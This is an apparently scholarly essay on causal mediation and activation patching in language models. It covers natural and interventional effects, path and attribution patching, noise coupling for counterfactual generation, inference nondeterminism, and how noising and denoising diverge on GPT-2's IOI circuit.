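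An interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when nobody has an indirect effect. In half of a hypothetical population, treatment raises the mediator M from 0 to 1, but M does not influence the outcome. In the other half, the outcome equals M, but treatment does not change M. Treatment therefore raises the share of the whole population with M = 1 by 1/2, and the probability of randomly drawing M = 1 rises by the same amount. The outcome depends on the drawn value in only half of the population, so the interventional indirect effect is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

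If researchers could tell the two halves apart beforehand, they could avoid the problem by drawing mediator values within each half. They can't do this in Miles's own counterexample, because the difference lies in the unobserved error term of a recanting witness. The interventional effect in that counterexample can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had expected such cases only in "extremely unusual settings", since the people whose mediator responds to treatment must be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles shows that ruling out this complete separation restores the sharp null criterion, but the interventional effect can still have the wrong sign even when all individual effects point the same way. He accepts that it is useful as a comparison of two policies for assigning treatment and mediator. In the worked example,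 the interventional effect is 0 for every q, although the total indirect effect varies from −1/2 to 1/2.

The separable effects approach divides the treatment into components and does not intervene on the mediator. Robins and colleagues use an example based on Pearl's work, in which smoking raises the risk of a heart attack partly through high blood pressure. Suppose nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes then have the blood pressure of non-smokers and the remaining exposure of smokers, the combination that Y(a, M(a')) describes. A future trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could test the prediction without setting anyone's blood pressure.

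In *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, Chen and Lin (2025) apply a slightly weaker version of Miles's criterion to separable effects. They find that separable effects also fail it if each component of the treatment lacks side effects only on average, but pass if no individual has such side effects. No trial can verify this second condition. Chen and Lin conclude that the natural indirect effect is the most fundamental of the three, and that researchers have to trade off a clear mediational meaning against testable assumptions.

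Liu and colleagues describe another option, recanting twins, which replaces the witness with a randomised version of itself. The resulting effects are zero whenever no individual has an effect along the path in question, but they generally differ from the natural path-specific effects.

### Running the same prompt twice

These substitutes are unnecessary for a neural network whose input fully determines its output. Suppose the followers and reversers are prompts, each with a main and a reference version. Noising, which inserts the stored M(0) into the main run, gives Y(1, M(0)) for each prompt. Averaging these values over prompts gives q, so patching shows which row of the table is true.

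Cross-world independence may well be false in this network, and it is usually false in real networks because most of their components share causes with the output. Exact intervention makes the assumption unnecessary.

Miles notes that the indirect effect for a single individual is never identifiable in people. In a network, researchers can measure it for each prompt, so they can check his sharp null directly by patching each prompt and looking for any change in the output. His objection applies again if they take replacement activations from randomly chosen prompts. A component can then appear to have an effect even if, for every prompt, either its activation is the same on the main and reference inputs or changing that activation doesn't affect the output.

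Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, handles the recanting witness itself. Suppose a component L feeds a later component M, and both also contribute to the output by other routes. To isolate what L contributes through its direct connection to M, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the main input and save L(a). Run the reference input and save every activation.
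2. Recompute M from the saved reference activations, with L(a) in place of L(a') in M's input and nothing else changed.
3. Run the reference input again with this new value of M inserted and L left at L(a').

L now sends its main-input value along the edge to M and its reference value along every other edge. Suppose L copies the input, M copies L, and the output is L + 2M. Changing the input from 0 to 1 then raises the output by 3. In path patching, the route through M accounts for 2 of this increase. The other 1 comes from sending L(a) directly to the output while M receives L(a').

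The procedure needs no assumption about how L(a) and L(a') are related, since the researcher has both. It also does not need the stronger assumption that Lai and colleagues require to separate all routes. The remaining difficulty is the number of routes, which would be 4,096 even with only one mediator in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

### A witness at every layer

Vaidyanathan and colleagues appear to disagree. They define a recanting witness as a variable that lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator, and say that standard interventional experiments cannot recover the path's effect when one is present. They point out that a transformer's residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator, and argue that this is a reason to suspect that the standard patching effect does not isolate a component's own contribution.

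Vaidyanathan and colleagues are right about the structure, but researchers can still compute the effect. The difficulty in people is that nobody knows which value of L(a) goes with which value of L(a'). In a network, the two runs supply both values for the same prompt, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' proof relies on this. To isolate the path through one head, they hold the incoming stream and the other heads in the layer at their reference values, set the chosen head to its main-input value, and recompute everything downstream. The result is exactly the output of a denoising run, so denoising gives the path-specific effect with the bypass blocked.

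Their concern is better understood as one about interpretation. Noising the same head can give a different number, and calling either number "the contribution of this head" leaves out the state of the rest of the network.

### Counterfactual claims about a single run

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base a broader objection on Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions by the evidence they need. The lowest rung concerns association, such as whether an activation predicts that a model will refuse a request. The middle rung concerns intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the activation had been different.

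Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not support claims on the next. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the middle rung and say that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Natural effects combine counterfactuals for the same individual, so activation patching would seem unable to establish them.

Counterfactuals, the top rung, are hard to establish for people because everything else about the individual must stay fixed, including background factors that nobody has measured. In a deterministic network, the prompt and the weights are the whole background, so running the prompt again with one activation changed shows what would have happened in that run. Joshi and colleagues discuss a prompt that led a model to comply with a harmful request. They accept that a given change would have caused a refusal in that forward pass,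 but they reject extending this conclusion to other inputs without a further model.

They also ask when activation patching coincides with counterfactual conditioning in transformers, and mention coupling through the residual stream as a case where the two might differ. For raw activations, they coincide whenever the researcher reruns the same input with the same weights and changes only the chosen activation. The coupling affects the size of the result and how far it generalises, but every background factor is still known.

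Their warning applies more strongly to claims about concepts and mechanisms. Patching can show that replacing a vector would have produced a refusal, but this does not establish that the vector represents refusal, that no other component could have done the same, or that the finding holds for new prompts. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. Examples include "encodes" and the word "the" in "the circuit". Exact intervention does not close this gap between a measured effect and its description.

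### States that no input produces

A state may not be worth computing even when it can be computed. Robins and colleagues point out that interventions on a mediator are often not well defined, and that some researchers therefore see no substance in the natural direct effect. This view rests on the principle of "no causation without manipulation", which Pearl rejects. He holds that causal relations exist whether or not anybody can manipulate them. The dispute matters less for neural networks, because setting an activation is a well-defined manipulation. But patching puts the network in a state that ordinary prompts may never produce, with one component responding to the reference input and the rest to the main input.

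Some questions require such a combination. Pearl cites a 1996 discrimination case in which a US court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Answering this means changing the employee's race but keeping their qualifications as they were, even if a different race would have led to a different education. Similarly, to find out whether the difference between two inputs reaches the output through a particular head, a researcher has to let the difference through at that head and block it elsewhere, or do the reverse.

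A patching result may be a poor guide to how the network behaves on the prompts it actually receives, even though it is a correct value of the network's function. This happens if later layers respond to an unfamiliar combination of activations in a way they never respond to a real prompt, and whether they do is an empirical question.

A researcher can run a partial check modeled on the nicotine-free cigarette by looking for a third prompt that gives the chosen component its reference value while leaving the rest of the network close to its state on the main input. If an ordinary run on this prompt gives nearly the same output as patching, the combined state is at least close to one the network can reach without intervention. If no such prompt exists, the effect through that component is still exact, but it describes a separation between routes that no input produces.

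## Where interventions stop being exact

In the cases discussed so far, researchers set the activation themselves and rerun the network, and the input and weights fully determine the output. These conditions often don't hold in work on large models. Patching every component can take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effects instead. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even without this randomness, the servers that run large models can return different outputs for the same prompt.

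### Estimating an intervention from a gradient

Patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. This is cheap for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly. For noising, the estimate is

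Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) ≈ (M(a) − M(a')) · ∂Y/∂M,

with the gradient taken on the main run. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradient for every component. For denoising, the researcher takes the gradient on the reference run.

The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the activation while everything else stays fixed, as in the toy network Y = αM + βB + γMB. The slope in M is α + γ on the main run, which is the total indirect effect, and α on the reference run, which is the pure indirect effect. Interaction between M and the bypass B therefore causes no error by itself.

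Curvature can make attribution patching inaccurate, because the method estimates an effect by multiplying the change in M by the slope at a single point. Suppose the output equals M when M is at most 1 and equals 1 when M is larger, and that M is 2 on the main input and 0 on the reference input. Patching gives an effect of 1 in both directions. The slope on the main run is 0, so attribution patching gives an estimate of 0 there. The slope on the reference run is 1, so the estimate there is 2 × 1 = 2, twice the true effect.

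Kramár and colleagues found that attention often behaves like the flat part of this curve. Once a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes barely move that weight, although a full patch may move it a lot. They also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers. If the two effects are 10 and −9, the true total is 1, but a gradient estimate of −10 for the second, an error of about 11%, gives a total of 0 and hides the component.

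Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching on the five components with the largest true effects. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On the IOI task in GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching. Most of the error came from curvature in the network downstream of the component, so correcting for curvature at the component itself did not help.

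Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes, reduced the error for GPT-2 on IOI from 18% to 12%, and splitting the correction into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. But for Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch moved the activations too far for the approximation to hold.

Confounding does not cause these errors, because the gradient is the effect of a very small intervention with the earlier layers held fixed. In the earlier example of a mediator that has no effect, the gradient is 0, so attribution patching correctly gives 0, whereas the regression gave 0.5.

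A researcher can also measure the error for any component by patching it. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task, so a few exact patches can help correct the estimates for components nobody has patched. This assumes that errors measured in some cases are similar in others, which further patches can test.

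Researchers often use attribution patching to choose candidate components and then patch only those. Patching the candidates reveals which ones were ranked too high, but it misses components that were ranked too low to be chosen. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a probable upper bound on any missed effect. Using the approximation doesn't reintroduce an identification problem, because each effect is still well defined and can still be measured with a forward pass.

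### Which step of an agent's run mattered

A language model's logits are a fixed function of its input, but the text it generates usually is not. The model converts the logits into probabilities, draws a token at random from them, adds it to the input and repeats. The result of a run therefore depends on the random draws as well as on the prompt and weights. To say what would have happened in a particular run under an intervention, a researcher has to decide how to treat those draws.

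This matters a great deal for agents, language models that take a series of actions such as looking up a record or issuing a refund. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks for the step that caused a failure by resampling one step from the same model and letting the agent continue. But this also resamples every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter when the important decision comes after it.

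Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how serious this is with a chain of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1:

1. The first step is a coin flip that affects nothing.
2. The second, a retrieval, is a coin flip that matters.
3. The third is another coin flip that affects nothing.
4. The fourth executes the decision. It draws a number u between 0 and 1, copies the retrieval if u is below 0.9, and does the opposite otherwise.

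The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the execution. In the run that Mahale analyses, u is 0.77 and the retrieval and execution are both 1, so the outcome is 1. The effect of a step is the average outcome after redrawing that step, minus the original outcome of 1.

With fresh noise, repeating the first step also repeats the retrieval and the execution. The average outcome falls to 0.5, an effect of −0.50. Repeating the retrieval has the same effect. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold on effect size can separate the first step, which does nothing, from the retrieval, which decides the outcome.

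With shared noise, all later steps reuse their original draws. Repeating the first step then changes nothing after it, so its effect is 0. Repeating the retrieval gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. The execution copies that result to the outcome because u is still 0.77, so the effect is −0.50. The last column of the table shows the effects when all later actions, not just their noise, keep their original values.

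| Step | Fresh noise | Shared noise | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, does nothing | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Third, does nothing | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

However, shared noise does not always single out the retrieval. On about one run in ten, u is 0.9 or more and the execution reverses the retrieval. One is then 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval's value, and the retrieval's effect is 0. Its direct effect on these runs still has size 0.25, but the path through the execution cancels it. Fresh noise also gives 0 on these runs.

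A different retrieval would not have changed the outcome of that run, so the zero is correct, but it doesn't mean that the retrieval did nothing. The two paths cancel exactly only because they have equal weight. Mahale kept the weights equal because this is the worst case for the shared-noise measure.

Shah handles the problem with fresh noise differently, by picking the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. In 60 runs of the chain, Mahale found that this rule always picked the execution, while the retrieval had the largest shared-noise effect in 52. Someone investigating a bad refund could reasonably use the rule to find where the outcome was settled, or the shared-noise effect to find whose action made the difference.

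### Sharing noise between different distributions

How to reuse u is obvious in Mahale's chain but less obvious in a language model, because changing an early step changes the probabilities of all the tokens that might follow. The same random number can then select a different token, depending on how the sampler turns numbers into tokens.

A common sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. Using the same random number in both runs is called quantile coupling. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the original run and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after the change. B's segment moves from 0.2–0.6 to 0.4–0.8, so half of the random numbers that gave B now give A, even though B's probability is the same. Overall, the two runs choose the same token 60% of the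 time.

Maximal coupling keeps the original token as often as the two distributions allow. In this example, it always keeps A and B and replaces C with A half the time, so the runs agree 80% of the time. The highest possible agreement is always 1 minus the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), which is 0.2 here.

Mahale compared quantile coupling and maximal coupling on synthetic distributions over 32 tokens, without running a language model. At a total variation distance of 0.179, the two draws agreed with probability 0.412 under quantile coupling and 0.821 under maximal coupling. Agreement under maximal coupling is one minus the distance, so it would be the same for any model at that distance. Agreement under quantile coupling depends heavily on the setup. With the distance held at 0.18, it ranged from 0.631 down to 0.0044 as Mahale varied the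 vocabulary size, up to 100,000 tokens, and how evenly the probability was spread. Maximal coupling needs both distributions at every draw, which requires one extra forward pass per step.

Higher agreement does not make maximal coupling more correct. Both couplings give each run exactly the right token probabilities and differ only in how they pair the outcomes of the two runs. No number of ordinary runs can show which pairing is right, just as no trial could show which followers had M(0) = 1. Different pairings can give opposite answers about what a model would have said, as in this special case of an example from *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025). Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time to each of two prompts, and has just answered "yes" to the first. It would certainly have answered "yes" to the second if the same draws produce "yes" for both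 prompts, and certainly "no" if opposite draws do.

Averages do not depend on how sampling noise is paired across runs. Suppose the mediator is the first sentence of an answer and the outcome is whether the answer ends in a refusal. A researcher can sample first sentences from the reference prompt a', place each after the main prompt a, and let the model continue. The share of refusals estimates the mean of Y(a, M(a')) for those two prompts under any pairing. The sampler draws separate noise for each token, so cross-world independence holds by construction once the prompts are fixed. The pairing matters only for claims about individual runs, such as whether a particular answer would have been a refusal or how many answers would have changed.

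### What Gumbel noise assumes

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, choose a pairing by adding an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest sum. This reproduces the model's usual probabilities exactly. To get a counterfactual, they change the model, keep the noise and pick the highest sum again. If nobody recorded the noise, they sample values that could have produced the observed text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same idea to generate counterfactual student writing, with the recovered noise controlling how closely the new text resembles the old.

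Ravfogel and colleagues tested edits that should affect only one fact. They edited GPT2-XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, then generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. About 55% of the new sentences mentioned Rome. Many also changed in other ways, for example by naming a pope as the museum's founder. They attribute these changes to side effects of the edit or to associations the model already had. But the amount of change also depends on how the sampler pairs original and counterfactual sentences, so it does not measure the effect of the edit alone. They cite work by Chatzi and colleagues in which Gumbel noise produced counterfactuals closer to the original text than the line-based sampler did.

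They acknowledge that the model's probabilities do not identify the counterfactual, and defend their choice with the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of decision-making. In that model, each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest total. If a language model's sampler works this way and there are more than two tokens, the noise has to be Gumbel, but a sampler need not work this way.

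Their other reason is counterfactual stability, which means that a token can replace the original only if the change raised its probability by a larger factor than the original's. Beckers replies that many noise models have this property and can disagree with each other. In an example from *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second one occurs. After a change, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The second outcome is now impossible, and seeing it happen gave no reason to favour either of the others. Gumbel noise nevertheless shifts their probabilities from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.35 and 0.65. One alternative is to report upper and lower bounds over many noise models, much like the bounds on natural effects in a trial.

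Beckers would avoid choosing a noise model by treating the sampling as truly random. The model's counterfactual output for another prompt is then a new sample on that prompt, independent of the original output. This approach is simple and works with any model. But when an agent's input contains its whole history, changing any step means resampling all later steps with fresh noise, so irrelevant steps would again appear to matter.

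Computers generate random numbers from a seed, so a researcher who controls the sampler and records the seed can replay the same noise exactly and get a definite answer. But with the line-based sampler, this answer depends partly on the order in which the sampler lists the tokens, which has nothing to do with the model's probabilities.

### Servers that do not reproduce a run

Rerunning a prompt may not give the same text, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports asking a large Qwen model 1,000 times at this setting to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and getting 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

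The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect a sum. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.1 if it starts with the last two. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions. The answer to one user's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the text then continues from a different word.

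Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time to generate 1,000 sequences rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for the serving software SGLang that has an average slowdown of about 34% and lets users fix a seed for sampled text. Results may still differ between hardware types or software versions, so both runs in a comparison need the same setup.

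Researchers who run a small model on their own machine can avoid most of this variation by keeping the batch the same, because the same computation on the same batch gives the same result. On a shared server, they can first rerun prompts without changing anything and measure how often the output differs. Shah reports how often replayed actions match the originals, and Mahale would not report any effect smaller than the difference between unchanged reruns.

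If the server's load is unrelated to the intervention, the differences in output it causes are random error, and averaging over many runs reduces their influence. But if a researcher runs the unpatched prompts one at a time and the patched ones in large batches, batch size differs systematically between the conditions and affects the output, so it confounds the comparison. The researcher can remove this confounding by using the same batch size for both conditions or by assigning runs to batches at random.

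## Interaction between one component and the rest of the network

A component's indirect effect can have two different values even when the network is deterministic and a researcher patches the component exactly. In the toy network, when M and its bypass B are redundant (the OR gate), the pure indirect effect α is 1 and the total indirect effect α + γ is 0. These values are reversed when the output needs both M and B (the AND gate). Both values are correct because the effect of changing M depends on whether B is on or off, which the phrase "the effect through M" doesn't specify.

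### How older practice avoided the problem

Baron and Kenny's product of coefficients gives a single number because it assumes that γ is 0. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* points out this limitation to clinical researchers.

When the assumption is false, the product can fall between the two effects. Suppose data on people follow the toy equation with a randomised treatment A in place of B, so that Y = αM + βA + γMA. Half of the people receive the treatment, which raises the mediator M by 1 on average. Nothing confounds M and Y, and M has the same variance in both groups. Each unit of M then adds α to the outcome among untreated people and α + γ among treated people. A regression without an interaction term averages these two slopes, so Baron and Kenny's procedure gives an indirect effect of α + γ/2. This equals 1/2 for both redundancy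 and joint necessity, although the two cases are opposites.

Epidemiologists raised the issue while regression was still the usual method. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, from 2004, constructs a population without confounding and leaves out everyone in whom treatment and mediator must act together to produce the outcome. The total effect in this population is 0.5646 and the direct effect is 0.3793, so subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0.1853. Multiplying the treatment's effect on the mediator (0.6036) by the mediator's effect on the outcome (0.3070) gives the same value. This agreement depends on leaving those people out. In general, the direct effect need not be part of the total effect, so subtracting it may not leave an indirect effect.

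VanderWeele's three-way decomposition drops the assumption. Written out in full, its mediated interaction is

Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').

VanderWeele later proposed a four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes in the same notation. The decomposition divides the pure direct effect into a controlled direct effect, with the mediator fixed at a chosen level m*, and a reference interaction, which corrects for the difference between m* and the mediator's actual reference value. In the toy network, the controlled direct effect is β and the reference interaction is 0 when m* = 0, and they are β + γ and −γ when m* = 1. Both pairs sum to β. This division is useful to anyone who sets an activation to a fixed value such as zero, but it does not change the pure and total indirect effects.

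Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interaction, which many analysts treat as a nuisance, often corresponds to something doctors and biologists already recognise. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the reflux stops, the inflammation heals, so the damage is dangerous only while its cause persists. In this simplified account, the effect is entirely mediated interaction. By contrast, high radiation exposure can permanently damage the reproductive organs, and the damage then causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, which is pure mediation. Clownfish are another example of mediated interaction. They are all born male, and one male in a group turns female, so the group of males produces the female, but offspring require both her and a male.

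All of their examples are cases of joint necessity, in which γ is positive. Neural networks also have many components that can substitute for one another, which makes γ negative. In a network, the four passes used for denoising and noising provide every term in the formula, so measuring the interaction requires no cross-world assumption.

### Interaction as averaged curvature

To prove that noising and denoising differ by exactly this amount, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the output as a function Φ(r, h), where h is what the component adds to the residual stream and r is what reaches the stream at that point by the bypass. Values from the main run are r and h, and values from the reference run are r' and h'. The two procedures then measure

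- denoising: Φ(r', h) − Φ(r', h')
- noising: Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h')

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the mediated interaction. Denoising and noising change the component by the same amount, but denoising holds the bypass at r' while noising holds it at r.

The residual stream allows a more informative formula. The component's output and the bypass simply add, so all later layers depend only on the sum z = r + h. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs and δ_B the change in the bypass. If z' is the stream on the reference input, the four passes produce the streams z', z' + δ_M, z' + δ_B and z' + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram. When the output is a smooth function Ψ(z), Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

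mediated interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. A stream with a single number makes this easy to check. Let Ψ(z) = z², z' = 0, δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 3. The four outputs are 0, 4, 9 and 25. Denoising gives 4 − 0 = 4 and noising gives 25 − 9 = 16. The difference is 12, which equals δ_M × δ_B times the second derivative, 2 × 3 × 2.

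The interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature inside the parallelogram. It is zero if the change of input leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add, as they do whenever the later layers are linear over the parallelogram. Either condition also makes the interaction zero in networks with kinks, where second derivatives do not exist everywhere.

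An interaction requires curvature that couples the component to its bypass, not just curvature in the component's own effect. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the component writes only to the first, the bypass changes only the second, and the output is the second coordinate plus the square of the first. Attribution patching would misestimate the component's effect because of the square, but denoising and noising would agree exactly. This coupling is common in trained transformers. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales the whole stream according to its overall spread, so each component's contribution depends on what the others have written.

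### How far the two effects disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They used exact patching to compute the mean pure and total indirect effects of every attention head on five tasks, then compared the two rankings of the heads with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
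|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They attribute the pattern to the similarity of the two inputs, since similar inputs keep δ_M and δ_B small. The two versions of IOI in GPT-2 small are the best evidence for this because they differ only in the reference input. When the reference input uses unrelated names (the pABC corruption), the correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509. For six heads, they also moved each head's activation gradually from its main value to its reference value, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

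The wording of two prompts is only a rough guide to that distance. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The reference input changes only 32 to 01, yet the correlation is about as low as for IOI with unrelated names. The formula depends on how far the activations move, which a researcher has to measure.

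A rank correlation also gives every head the same weight. Most heads have little effect on a given task, and the order of those heads can change a great deal without affecting any conclusion about the circuit. The correlations alone therefore do not show that the two effects differ for the important heads, although the effects do differ for those heads on IOI.

The results also explain why the problem went unnoticed for some time. Vig and colleagues found the two effects nearly equal in their 2020 work on gender bias and assumed there was no interaction. Their sentences differed in a single pronoun, and the bound on the interaction is small in that case.

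Tests on artificial networks can also miss the interaction. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test circuit-finding methods on a network whose mechanism they already know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs from a benchmark called InterpBench. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass rarely feed into the same nonlinear step. Doing well on these programs therefore doesn't show that a method can handle the interaction in a trained model.

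### Heads that each ranking misses

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is useful for studying individual heads because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what most of them do, partly by disabling whole groups. In the sentence about Mary and John, duplicate token, induction and previous token heads together detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to make later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output, while negative name movers make the correct name less likely. Several backup name movers have larger effects when the name movers are disabled.

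Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each reference input. The effects below are in units of logit difference. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, and the numbers in brackets are ranks among all 144 heads, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Mediated interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
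| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Noising makes the name movers look unimportant. Copying L9H9's main activation into the reference run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Resetting L9H9 in the main run (noising) lowers it by only 0.294, because the rest of the network makes up for most of the loss. Ranking heads by noising also misses backup heads. Four of them behave much like name movers, but they rank 4–12 under denoising and 15–128 under noising.

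Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about this kind of compensation, because backup heads usually restore less than the original head contributed, so its effect shrinks but stays visible. This is true of L9H9 but not of L9H6, because resetting L9H6 improves the model's answer on average. A researcher who ranked heads by the absolute size of their total indirect effect would still place L9H6 ninth, but it would look like a harmful head.

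Denoising, in turn, misses heads that noising finds. The circuit has 26 heads, nine of which are duplicate token, induction or previous token heads. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising. These heads carry the information that a name occurs twice. This information is of little use in the reference run, because the name movers copy names from the prompt, and the reference prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". L8H6, the most important head under noising, drops to rank 133 under denoising for much the same reason.

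Denoising favours late components because their activations already contain the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the neuron's activation depends on the head and both words. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising shows that the answer depends on the neuron, the head and both words.

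### The scale of the outcome

Whether two contributions interact also depends on how the researcher measures the output. Epidemiologists face the same problem with risks. If one factor doubles a risk of 1%, another triples it and both together raise it to 6%, the factors do not interact on a ratio scale. They do interact on a difference scale, because they add 1 and 2 percentage points separately but 5 together.

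Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the logit difference between them is 0 on the reference input. The mediator and the bypass each add 2 to this difference, regardless of the other. In logits, the pure and total indirect effects are both 2, half of the total effect of 4, and there is no interaction. Logit differences of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 50.0%, 88.1% and 98.2%. Denoising the mediator therefore raises the probability by 38.1 percentage points, while noising it lowers the probability by 10.1 points. These changes are 79% and 21% of the total effect of 48.2 points.

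Changing the starting point can remove this interaction or reverse it, even though both contributions stay at 2 logits.

| Logit difference on the reference input | Pure indirect effect (points) | Total indirect effect (points) | Mediated interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1 | 10.1 | −28.0 |
| −2 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 0 |
| −4 | 10.1 | 38.1 | +28.0 |

On the probability scale, the same two components look redundant in the first row, independent in the second and jointly necessary in the third. The conversion from logits to probabilities is part of the function Ψ, and its curve bends upwards below 50% and downwards above 50%.

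Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for this reason. The logits are close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed number of logits. Adding 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that logits are not always the natural unit, for example when a component responds to the logit difference that earlier layers built up.

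Results like those in published work can depend on whether effects are measured in probability or logit difference. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the effects at the last subject token with those at the middle subject tokens. The effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times as large when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured in logit difference. The smaller ratio is much weaker evidence that the model processes the fact at the last subject token.

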